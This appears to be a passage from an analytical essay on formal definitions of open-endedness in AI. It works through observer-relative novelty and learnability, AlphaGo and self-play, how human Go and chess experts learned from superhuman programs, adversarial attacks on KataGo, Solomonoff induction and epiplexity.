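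Subtracting the noise requires someone to decide what counts as noise. An observer with a complete statistical model of mutation and selection could treat the whole history of life as noise and find nothing novel in it. That may be the right answer for such an observer, but it would mean that natural evolution is open-ended only to observers who don't fully understand it.

The paper also proposes a more practical form of learnability, in which a longer history should be unlikely to make a prediction worse:

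$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta.$$

Hughes and colleagues call this weaker, but it is stricter for the switch because it concerns individual runs instead of averages. An observer one tick away predicts "no flip" with 90% confidence. That forecast is wrong one time in ten, and its loss is then 3.32 bits, more than that of any older forecast. At longer range, the chance that a more recent observation gives a worse forecast approaches one half. The switch therefore fails the condition for every constant $\delta$ below one half.

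They describe in words a matching change to novelty, that the loss should be unlikely to fall for later artifacts. The switch also has trouble meeting this condition. The frozen observer's loss falls from one tick to the next whenever the switch was on the opposite side from where the observer last saw it, which at long range happens almost half the time. These variants may exclude too much, because many worthwhile discoveries first make people's predictions worse. The paper leaves open whether $\delta$ should be constant or depend on the times involved, and a $\delta$ that grew with the distance between those times could allow the switch to qualify again.

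### Compression instead of prediction

Appendix B restates the definition in terms of compression, and this version turns out to contain a minimum gap already. After a history $h_t$ of $t$ artifacts, the observer has a code $C_{h_t}$ that turns any artifact into a string of zeros and ones. The length of the string, $|C_{h_t}(X_T)|$, replaces the loss. With the same quantifiers as before, novelty and learnability become

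$$|C_{h_t}(X_{T'})| > |C_{h_t}(X_T)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |C_{h_{t'}}(X_T)| < |C_{h_t}(X_T)|.$$

Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent "under appropriate conditions". The switch shows that those conditions matter a lot. A frozen observer has one code for left and one for right, so there are at most two code lengths. Some later tick must use the longest code still to come, and no tick after it can have a longer one. Any system with finitely many artifacts fails the compression version for the same reason, so on this point that version agrees with Sigaud and colleagues.

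Learnability is very demanding here because lengths are whole numbers, so each further artifact an observer sees must save at least one bit on every later artifact. For the hundredth artifact, the number of bits needed must fall with each step from the observer who has seen one artifact to the observer who has seen 99, so the first of these must need at least 98 bits. With an efficient code, the random walk falls far short of this, since an observer has to be about four times closer to a position to save a single bit on it. Few systems that people would call open-ended could meet the requirement either.

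The appendix relaxes this slightly by allowing codes that reproduce an artifact only approximately. Each observer and artifact then has a rate-distortion curve, which shows how many bits the observer needs for each permitted amount of error. The idea is that these curves should rise for later artifacts and fall as the observer sees more. The paper leaves to future work whether this must hold for every amount of error or only on average.

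### Wording that sounds like a concession

The definition does not contain the word "interesting", but Hughes and colleagues say that interestingness is "represented" by the observer's choice of loss. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features that the observer decides are useful to learn about. The research student may ignore a paper's font and pay close attention to a new method, so the student's loss should score predictions about methods but not fonts.

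A critic could reply that this is the fixed-objective objection again, because the student's interests determine which differences between papers count, just as Lehman and Stanley's interests determined which differences between maze robots counted.

Hughes and colleagues also call the observer "a free parameter of great importance". The formula can't classify a system until somebody chooses an observer, much as novelty search can't run until somebody chooses a distance measure.

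Critics can find even stronger support in footnote 2, which requires the loss to be "fixed in advance without any knowledge of the system". They say every open-ended search contains a standard fixed in advance. The rule is sensible, because without it an observer could discard the system's artifacts, construct their own and find those novel and learnable. A research student could likewise ignore a stack of papers, invent a private line of research and call the stack open-ended.

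The critics usually suspect designers of fitting the system to a standard, and the footnote does not prevent this because its rule is aimed only at observers who fit their standard to the system. An engineer who knew that the observer would use log loss could submit the switch and pass the test. Goodhart's law therefore applies to this definition as soon as somebody builds a system to satisfy it.

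### What a fixed loss leaves undecided

However, a fixed loss does not single out any artifact. In the maze, closeness to the goal ranks every position permanently, whereas log loss cannot rank artifacts until someone makes a prediction. The same switch position has a loss of 0.15 bits if the observer expected it and 3.32 bits if they expected the other one.

The observer's predictions also change as the history grows, so a design that would surprise the aerospace student this year may be routine next year. No artifact or set of artifacts completes the task, because the novelty condition requires that something harder to predict come after whatever the system has produced so far. Novelty search in a bounded space differs in that Wiegand could identify a full archive as its end point.

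The observer has no influence on the system either, since in the formalism artifacts pass only from the system to the observer. Hughes and colleagues mention this "requirement that the observer cannot intervene on the system" only in passing, while comparing their definition with four conditions for open-ended evolution that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014. As long as the requirement holds, the loss cannot act as a selection criterion, because it never affects what the system keeps.

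Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition but do not read it as a concession that a target always exists. They maintain that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicitly specified objective, which is compatible with the definition if "objective" means something that the system itself pursues.

I think the text concedes a standard of judgement, one part of which is fixed. It does not concede a goal state. Whether it concedes a selection criterion depends on how people use the definition when they build something.

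### The four questions

The definition fixes the loss beforehand but lets the observer's model change. This fits human observers poorly, because people who study a subject often change their minds about what matters in it. A student might start reading a laboratory's papers for the methods and come to care more about a problem the papers raised. The definition allows the student to get better at predicting methods, but footnote 2 does not allow the laboratory's work to change what the student's loss measures. Sigaud and colleagues' observer can change standards, so on this question the 2024 definition is more exposed to the objection than the 2023 one.

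An external observer's standard does not steer the system. But when Hughes and colleagues discuss how to build open-ended systems, they write that producing novelty and learnability requires continual adaptation in the context of the observer's "evolving prior beliefs". A system that adapts this way needs some information about those beliefs.

They suggest using a proxy observer to guide the system towards what the external observer will find novel and learnable. The vision-language model in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* is one example. The proxy's standard is a selection criterion, so the critics are right about such a system, even if the external observer never intervenes in it.

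As with the 2023 definition, the observer's standard limits what counts as open-ended but not what a system can produce. It does limit what a system can produce when builders use the observer to guide the search. The paper recommends human observers partly because aiming for things that people value "narrows the search space considerably", and a narrower search misses some things.

The observer can be anyone, including an AI system. Hughes and colleagues prioritize human observers because they want artifacts that are valuable to people, and they argue that this priority matters for safety if systems surpass human abilities. They also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree. Until that happens, a system can start or stop counting as open-ended when the observer changes, and their examples include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

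## One system, several observers: AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. The choice is surprising in a dispute about objectives, because engineers trained AlphaGo only to win at Go.

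AlphaGo improved through self-play, or playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. Given a board position, a neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A search uses these numbers to explore many continuations, and should find a better move than the network's first choice. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. Both sides then play slightly better in the next round.

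The artifacts here are the policies that AlphaGo went through during training. Hughes and colleagues argue that these are novel to experts, because they beat the best professionals with moves that professionals would rarely play. They also consider the policies learnable, because people can study them and do better against AlphaGo. But AlphaGo keeps finding new policies that beat even people who have studied the old ones.

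### An amateur, a professional and an oracle

Other observers judge the system differently. An average player finds AlphaZero's policies novel earlier in training than an expert does. But at some point the style becomes so unusual that the average player can't improve by studying it, so the policies are no longer learnable for that player.

The third observer is an oracle that plays Go perfectly. It judges each policy by how often that policy beats it, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that it never finds one novel. This is clearest if the oracle always takes the side that wins under perfect play. It then beats the last policy as easily as the first, so the results never surprise it.

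Whether the system counts as open-ended depends on which predictions are scored, as well as on what the oracle knows. If the oracle predicted AlphaZero's moves instead of the results, it could be wrong quite often, because it can know the best move without knowing which mistake a particular policy will make.

Hughes and colleagues don't apply the oracle's score to the professional. Doing so creates a problem, because novelty would end at about the point where AlphaGo became superhuman. Suppose a professional who can judge the odds accurately predicts the result of a game against each policy, and we score the predictions by log loss. The expected loss is 0.29 bits when the professional wins 95% of games, and it rises to 1 bit when the two are evenly matched. As AlphaGo pulls ahead, the results become easier to predict, and the loss falls back to 0.29 bits when AlphaGo wins 95% of games and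 to 0.08 bits when it wins 99%.

All three verdicts make sense if the score is how often the observer loses. A professional who stopped studying would lose more often to later policies, and one who continued would lose less often to any given policy. The average player would eventually lose every game, with or without study. The oracle would never lose. This score doesn't measure prediction, so it fits the definition only loosely, but it seems closest to what the example is meant to show.

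It also makes the observer's standard the same as AlphaGo's training objective. Winning is then both the selection criterion and the standard of judgement, as the goal location was in Lehman and Stanley's maze. Perfect play is then the goal state.

### Why the objective does not disqualify AlphaGo

The 2024 definition depends only on what a system produces, not on how the system chooses it. Hughes and colleagues never denied that AlphaGo has a fixed objective, so a critic who proves that it has one does not contradict them. The definition avoids the fixed-objective objection without answering it. An answer would have to show that open-ended search has no objective, or that its objective does no harm.

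AlphaGo supports a weaker claim, that a fixed selection criterion can produce a long series of policies that surprise people. This works partly because winning is relative to an opponent. Hughes and colleagues note that a system built to create an AI that passes the Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it is human, need not produce anything new after it succeeds. In self-play, success creates a stronger opponent, so the program has room to improve until it plays perfectly. Perfect play is very remote because Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions.

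AlphaGo fits poorly with some other descriptions of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues themselves write that open-ended systems often lack well-defined objectives, and Sheth and colleagues' description rules out a fixed, explicit objective. AlphaGo has such an objective, so either it is a poor example of open-endedness or Sheth and colleagues' description is too narrow.

### What professionals learned

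Hughes and colleagues claim that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo, citing *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). That study measured the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played against each other between 1950 and 2021, not win rates against AlphaGo.

For each human move, KataGo picked its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each. A human move that left the player's chances three percentage points lower than KataGo's move scored 97 out of 100. The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

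Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. After 2016 and 2017, professionals left the known sequences sooner. Before then, their novel moves scored about 0.61 points below their other moves, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

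Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed it, and by then nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. The players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

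This is good evidence that professionals learned something general, though comparing periods cannot prove that the programs caused it. KataGo also supplied the standard of quality, so the scores show that people came to play more of the moves KataGo rates highly. Scientific American's report on the study added that the improvement might not be enough to beat superhuman programs consistently.

Other studies complicate the timing. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves and concluded that professionals learned after they could see a program's reasoning as well as its moves. Players without access to such programs did not improve. Karlsson, in an essay on the same research, dates the change to 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. This matters for learnability because an observer may learn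 little from a policy's published games but much more from asking the same policy about any position.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, years before AlphaGo, when weaker Go programs were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled above its pre-AlphaGo level. This may mean that professionals learned most of what they could from AlphaGo within a few years, in which case it would be only finitely open-ended for them.

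None of these studies tests the definition directly, because the professionals studied finished programs and not the series of policies that came before them. A direct test looks feasible, since KataGo's full training history is public. Experimenters could show professionals successive versions, ask them to predict how later ones would play, and check whether the predictions were less accurate for versions further ahead and became more accurate with study.

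### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) came closer to such a test in chess. The researchers looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that strong players might not have, then tried to teach players those ideas.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, which suggested that the program had only recently learned to handle them. In each position they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had explored and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the chosen line from the others, and treated this direction as a candidate concept.

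The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it then chose the right moves in new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games represented better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

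Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which work out at these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
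| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then brought it back to that square. The grandmaster called this "clever". On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster found two of AlphaZero's four moves, having found none before.

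All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the evidence is weak, because there was no comparison group who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned more than their scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

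Schut and colleagues' filters resemble novelty and learnability, but both filters make their comparisons inside AlphaZero's network. The grandmasters had to confirm that the concepts were new and teachable to people, and "correct" still meant agreeing with AlphaZero.

### What self-play missed

A system can keep surprising and teaching its observers while leaving a large gap in what it has explored. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". As evidence, they cite Wang and colleagues, who trained a program specifically to beat KataGo.

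The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones, then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

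The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and beat a highly ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness. The professionals could learn from the program without discovering the weakness.

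KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attack soon stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the updated program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions, and a newly trained attacker won 56% of games. They also tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it. When they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, a new attacker won 78% of games. All three figures come from games in which the defending program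 searched very deeply.

The defences made attacks harder. One attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program searched lightly, but in only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Still, none of the defences stopped every new attack, and no later defence seems to have either.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Training a program only against a copy of itself does little to correct mistakes that the copy never exploits. The intended objective was to win at Go, but self-play rewards beating an opponent with the same weaknesses.

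The attacks also look different to different observers. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against. Programs that learned to stop one variation gained little protection against the next. A person watching the series would see the same trick repeated, even though the defending program kept losing to it.

### A game that people invented

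Hughes and colleagues suggest that people find the artifacts of self-play novel and learnable "largely because it was humans who invented the game". The rules also keep the search manageable by limiting what a program can try.

They offer no test of this explanation, but the chess study gives it some support, because Schut and colleagues could connect AlphaZero's new concepts to ideas that players already had names for, such as gaining space or keeping the king safe. But people have also come to understand planets and cells, which nobody invented, so the game's human origin can't be the whole reason.

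If the explanation is even partly right, the people who made Go set part of the standard, because they decided what counts as winning and both AlphaGo and its observers adopted their definition. The exact wording of the rules can matter too. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had found a simpler attack that made KataGo pass too early, while a few of the attacker's stones still stood in its territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them. Under the strict computer rules that KataGo used, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo lost the territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but its success depended on this particular definition of winning.

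AdA, the agent whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training, depends more visibly on its designers. They supplied its tasks, and training favours those from which the agent can currently learn most, so it gains new skills in an order that a human can follow. Hughes and colleagues infer that AdA would almost certainly not remain open-ended with ten times as much computing power. That limit comes from the range of tasks and the size of the network, both of which the designers chose.

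A system doesn't need many tasks to keep improving. AlphaGo plays only Go, but self-play gives it a harder opponent each time it improves. AdA, by contrast, needs somebody to build a richer world once it has learned all it can from the current one. Hughes and colleagues don't estimate how long AlphaGo could keep improving, but it too would stop if it ever reached perfect play.

### AlphaGo's target

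The rules for winning at Go were fixed long before AlphaGo was trained and stayed the same throughout training, but what a policy had to do to win changed because its opponent improved along with it.

AlphaGo is also trained to win, so the critics are right that it has a selection criterion. A professional player who studies its policies does not influence them. Hughes and colleagues add that AlphaGo observes itself, since it plays against its own policy and learns from what its search finds. This makes it a proxy observer, whose standard is also winning.

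The rules set a hard limit, because no policy can make an illegal move. Self-play adds a softer limit. KataGo could have learned to handle the ring positions, which were always legal, but its practice games provided too little training signal for it to do so.

Different people set different parts of the standard for AlphaGo. The inventors of Go defined winning, and the engineers chose to train AlphaGo to win and to use self-play. Professional players judge only whether they find the resulting policies novel and learnable. An oracle can judge the same policies by the same rules and find nothing new.

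## Whether an ideal observer could settle the matter

Under the 2024 definition, AlphaGo can be open-ended to a professional but not to a perfect player. This raises the worry that whether a system is open-ended depends only on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues discuss this worry in an appendix to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They connect it to an earlier workshop talk, given by Stanley and Soros in 2016, on the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness, and to Stepney and Hickinbotham's earlier work *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*.

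Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system eventually behaves in ways its current model doesn't cover, so any measure based on that model stops working. They studied Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are short programs that copy one another. Some molecules become parasites, which are copied but never copy others, and the rest evolve defences against them. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, explain that the analysis began with measures that suit any evolving system, then moved to ones designed for particular innovations in Stringmol. Detecting open-endedness is therefore open-ended too, because new kinds of innovation need new measures. Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, had already applied a simple model of open-endedness to itself and found that the concept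 expanded.

This is a different problem from subjectivity, since two observers could agree about everything and still find their shared measure out of date. It bears on the 2024 definition, in which the observer's predictions can change but the loss can't. Suppose the loss scores only how fast molecules copy. If they evolve a defence that leaves their copying speed the same, the defence won't affect the loss.

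Channon and colleagues report general agreement that researchers should define open-ended evolution by its behaviour, such as continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity. But Soros and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure it, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) still describes the definition as debated.

### Fixing the observer

Hughes and colleagues first reply that a claim about open-endedness becomes objective once someone specifies the observer. People can then prove theorems about it and test it experimentally, for example by measuring how well humans predict a system's output. Similarly, whether a book is too hard becomes a question of fact only once we know who will read it.

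Under an observer-relative definition, a judgment about open-endedness can still be wrong. If two people disagree about whether AlphaGo is open-ended and both have the same professional player in mind as the observer, at least one of them is wrong.

However, the reply doesn't specify which observer to choose. "Humans" is too vague, because average and professional Go players are both human and reach different verdicts. A verdict can also be objective without being sensible. For example, under the literal formula, the two-position switch discussed earlier is provably open-ended to an observer who knows how often it flips.

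### Solomonoff induction

In their second, more ambitious reply, they leave open whether all "reasonable" observers would judge the same systems to be open-ended, but suggest one way this could happen. They argue that if reasonable observers are those whose predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction, all of them would eventually agree.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and combines their weighted predictions of what comes next. Suppose the data are 01010101. A very short program prints "01" forever, while a longer one prints "01" four times and then switches to zeros. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has more weight, so the method assigns a high probability to another 0 followed by a 1.

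To make this exact, choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs as strings of zeros and ones. A program $p$ with $|p|$ digits gets the weight $2^{-|p|}$, which is the chance of typing it by tossing a fair coin for each digit. The probability that the method assigns to a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\ \text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

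The sum leaves out any program that adds digits to one already included. The prediction for the next symbol $a$ is the ratio $M(a \mid x) = M(xa)/M(x)$. When new data arrive, programs that predicted something else drop out, and the others keep their relative weights.

The main theorem, which Solomonoff published in 1978, concerns data from any source whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Let $\mu$ be the true probabilities, $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that calculates them, and $x_{<t}$ the symbols before time $t$. For a sequence of zeros and ones,

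$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{a\in\{0,1\}}\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2 + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the choice of universal computer. The left side adds up the expected squared errors over an infinite future. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, and with probability one the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the source at the start, apart from the fact that it is computable.

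Two observers who use different universal computers will therefore end up making nearly the same predictions. But the theorem gives no maximum time for this that holds for every pair of observers. For any program, someone can design a universal computer on which that program is one digit long, and an observer who uses that computer will keep making the program's predictions until the data contradict them.

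Observers with nearly equal predictions can also reach different verdicts. The conditions for novelty and learnability depend on which of two expected losses is larger, so two observers whose forecasts differ by a billionth can rank two almost equal losses in opposite orders. The conditions must hold at every time $t$, including early times when the observers' predictions may still be far apart.

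### Same predictions, different losses

The observers can still disagree about open-endedness even if their predictions become identical. The theorem covers only their predictions, but the definition also requires a loss, which represents what the observer finds interesting.

Suppose each artifact a system produces consists of the position of the switch and the result of a fair coin toss. Anna and Ben both know the exact probabilities of each, so they make the same forecasts. Anna's loss depends only on the switch forecast, so it rises with distance and falls with more recent observations. Ben's loss depends only on the coin forecast, so it is 1 bit regardless of distance or what he has seen. The system therefore satisfies the definition for Anna but fails both conditions for Ben.

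A defender could insist that reasonable observers score the whole artifact. Those observers would then have to care about every detail, including the font of a scientific paper and the exact shade of every dot in a photograph. Someone would also have to decide what counts as the whole artifact. For AlphaGo, it could be the policy or the results of its games.

### An observer who runs out of surprises

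A second difficulty arises when the system is a deterministic computer program, as most simulated worlds are. Their "random" events come from a formula that starts from a fixed number called a seed, so someone who knows the code and the seed can reproduce the entire run.

Let $q$ be the shortest program that prints the system's whole infinite sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, written as zeros and ones. For every $t$, the output of $q$ begins with the first $t$ artifacts. So $q$ contributes $2^{-|q|}$ to the sum that defines $M$, unless a shorter beginning of $q$ is already in the sum, in which case the contribution is larger. Either way,

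$$M(X_1 \ldots X_t) \ge 2^{-|q|}.$$

Mathematicians call this property dominance. Now let $L_t = -\log_2 M(X_1 \ldots X_t)$. This is the total log loss that the observer has paid on the first $t$ artifacts while predicting them one at a time, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum of losses. Dominance gives

$$L_t \le |q| \quad\text{for all } t.$$

The definition also needs the loss $\ell(t,T)$ of an observer who stops at time $t$ and predicts a later artifact $X_T$. That observer's probability for $X_T$ must be at least the probability of the true sequence all the way from $X_{t+1}$ to $X_T$, since this is one of the ways in which $X_T$ can come about. Therefore

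$$\ell(t,T) \le -\log_2\frac{M(X_1\ldots X_T)}{M(X_1\ldots X_t)} = L_T - L_t \le |q| - L_t.$$

The loss on any future artifact is at most the length of the shortest program minus the loss already incurred. Measuring $q$ on a different universal computer changes the bound by a constant.

In a small example that confirms the arithmetic, an observer considers only four programs. One repeats 0000 and has weight 1/2, and another repeats 0101 and has weight 1/4. The other two repeat 0011 and 0001, and each has weight 1/8. The system runs the program that repeats 0001, whose weight corresponds to a length of 3 bits.

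| Tick | Symbol | Probability the observer gave it | Loss in bits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 83% | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 2.32 | 3.00 |
| 5 onwards | 0001 repeated | 100% | 0.00 | 3.00 |

After four ticks the observer has paid exactly 3 bits and is never surprised again.

The novelty condition as literally written can hold under the bound, since the switch meets it with an expected loss that never exceeds 1 bit. But the bound rules out the version with a minimum gap, because if each rise must be at least $\varepsilon$, there can be at most $|q|/\varepsilon$ of them. Since $L_t$ never falls and never exceeds $|q|$, it must also level off, and the observer then predicts all later artifacts almost perfectly.

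This could take a long time. If a simulation's code and seed fill a million bits, the bound allows up to a million artifacts that each take the observer a full bit to encode when they arrive. The ideal observer might find such a system finitely open-ended, but not forever if we require a minimum gap.

Truly random systems are not much better. The observer's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and if we subtract the noise, as Hughes and colleagues suggest in another context, nothing remains. So ideal observers might well agree, but only that no computable system stays open-ended. They are in the same position as the oracle that plays perfect Go.

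People keep being surprised because they have limited memory and time and cannot try every program. Solomonoff induction removes all these limits, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Agreement among ideal observers is therefore weak evidence about what would be open-ended to any observer that could exist.

### Measuring structure with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, noting that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet training takes thousands of hours on specialised chips and what the network learns takes up megabytes. In theories that assume unlimited computing power, this training creates almost no information. They propose epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract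 from data.

The observer has to describe data $X$ with the help of a program $P$ that calculates probabilities and generates samples within a time limit $T$. The full description consists of the program itself, which takes $|P|$ bits, and the data encoded according to the program's probabilities. The best program makes the total as short as possible:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ within time } T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

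The epiplexity is the length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$. The second part of the description, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. A simple repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little entropy. Uniform noise on a television has a lot of entropy but hardly any epiplexity, because a very short program can assign the same probability to every picture.

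Finzi and colleagues illustrate the measure with elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

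With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, so the models kept improving slowly and epiplexity was high. An ideal observer would hardly distinguish these cases, because it needs only 8 bits to pick out one rule from 256 and can calculate the rest.

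The main experiment compared English text from the web, records of chess games and small images using the same computing budget. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why models trained on text can do so many other things, while models trained on images usually can't.

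These figures are estimates, since nobody can search through all programs. One method takes the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. A more rigorous method, used for the comparison, counts the bits needed to reproduce a trained network. The first method typically gives values several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order, so the ranking of text, chess and images is more trustworthy than the numbers.

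### A time limit in place of an observer

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, but it suggests a definition of open-endedness that they do not offer themselves. A system would be open-ended for an observer with time limit $T$ if the epiplexity of its growing output had no upper bound.

This criterion would exclude the trivial systems that cause trouble for the earlier definitions. Suppose that a program $P_0$ calculates a system's true probabilities within the time limit. No other program can encode the data in fewer bits on average than $P_0$ does, so a longer program can never have a smaller total. It follows that

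$$S_T(X) \le |P_0|.$$

Counting, the switch and the random walk all have very short programs of this kind. Their epiplexity stays small no matter how long they run, apart from the few bits needed to state the length of the record.

The same inequality shows that epiplexity still depends on the observer. Any system is closed, in this sense, to an observer with enough time to calculate its probabilities. Its epiplexity can grow without limit only for slower observers, who have to learn its patterns because they don't have time to work out the result step by step.

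A further experiment with rule 54 seems to show this. Epiplexity first rose with the computing budget as the models learned more of the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Past a certain budget, it dropped abruptly, and a model that wrote out the intermediate rows became the better choice. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the simple rule itself. So an observer with a moderate budget finds more structure in rule 54 than one with a small budget or a very large one.

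Finzi and colleagues regard such drops as uncommon. In principle, a short program might reproduce natural data by simulating the laws of physics, but they consider it far too slow for any observer that could physically exist. This leaves a more modest hope of convergence, that realistic observers might agree even if ideal ones would not be useful. Using published results on how loss falls as models grow, they estimated epiplexity at a compute budget more than a million times larger than in their main experiment, and text still had higher epiplexity than images. But the two comparisons used different estimation methods and different amounts of data, so this result is only suggestive.

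Besides setting the time limit, somebody has to decide whether to compress the data first, and that decision resembles the choice of a loss. When Finzi and colleagues passed images through a compression step that replaces small details with entries from a fixed list, their estimate of epiplexity rose significantly. They think the step probably lets a model concentrate on larger, more meaningful features. They also acknowledge that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of whether it is useful for a particular task, so Anna and Ben could agree on the epiplexity of every system and still care about different parts of the structure.

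A defender of the original reply could change Solomonoff's method instead. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "speed prior", which favours programs that are fast as well as short. Unlike Solomonoff's weights, it can be calculated by a computer, but someone still has to choose how much speed should count.

### The ideal observer's standard

Choosing a universal computer fixes the weights in Solomonoff induction, although the predictions still change. If observers use log loss on whole artifacts, their entire standard is fixed beforehand. Epiplexity likewise requires a time limit and an encoding of the data.

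Neither standard influences a system if people use it only to measure that system. But Finzi and colleagues want people to use epiplexity to choose training data, which would make it a selection criterion. They also report that an existing method, which favours data on which a model's loss is falling fastest, selected data with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, although its designers had not aimed for this.

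Like the earlier standards, these two limit only which systems count as open-ended. No deterministic program can meet the ideal observer's standard indefinitely if that standard requires a minimum gap.

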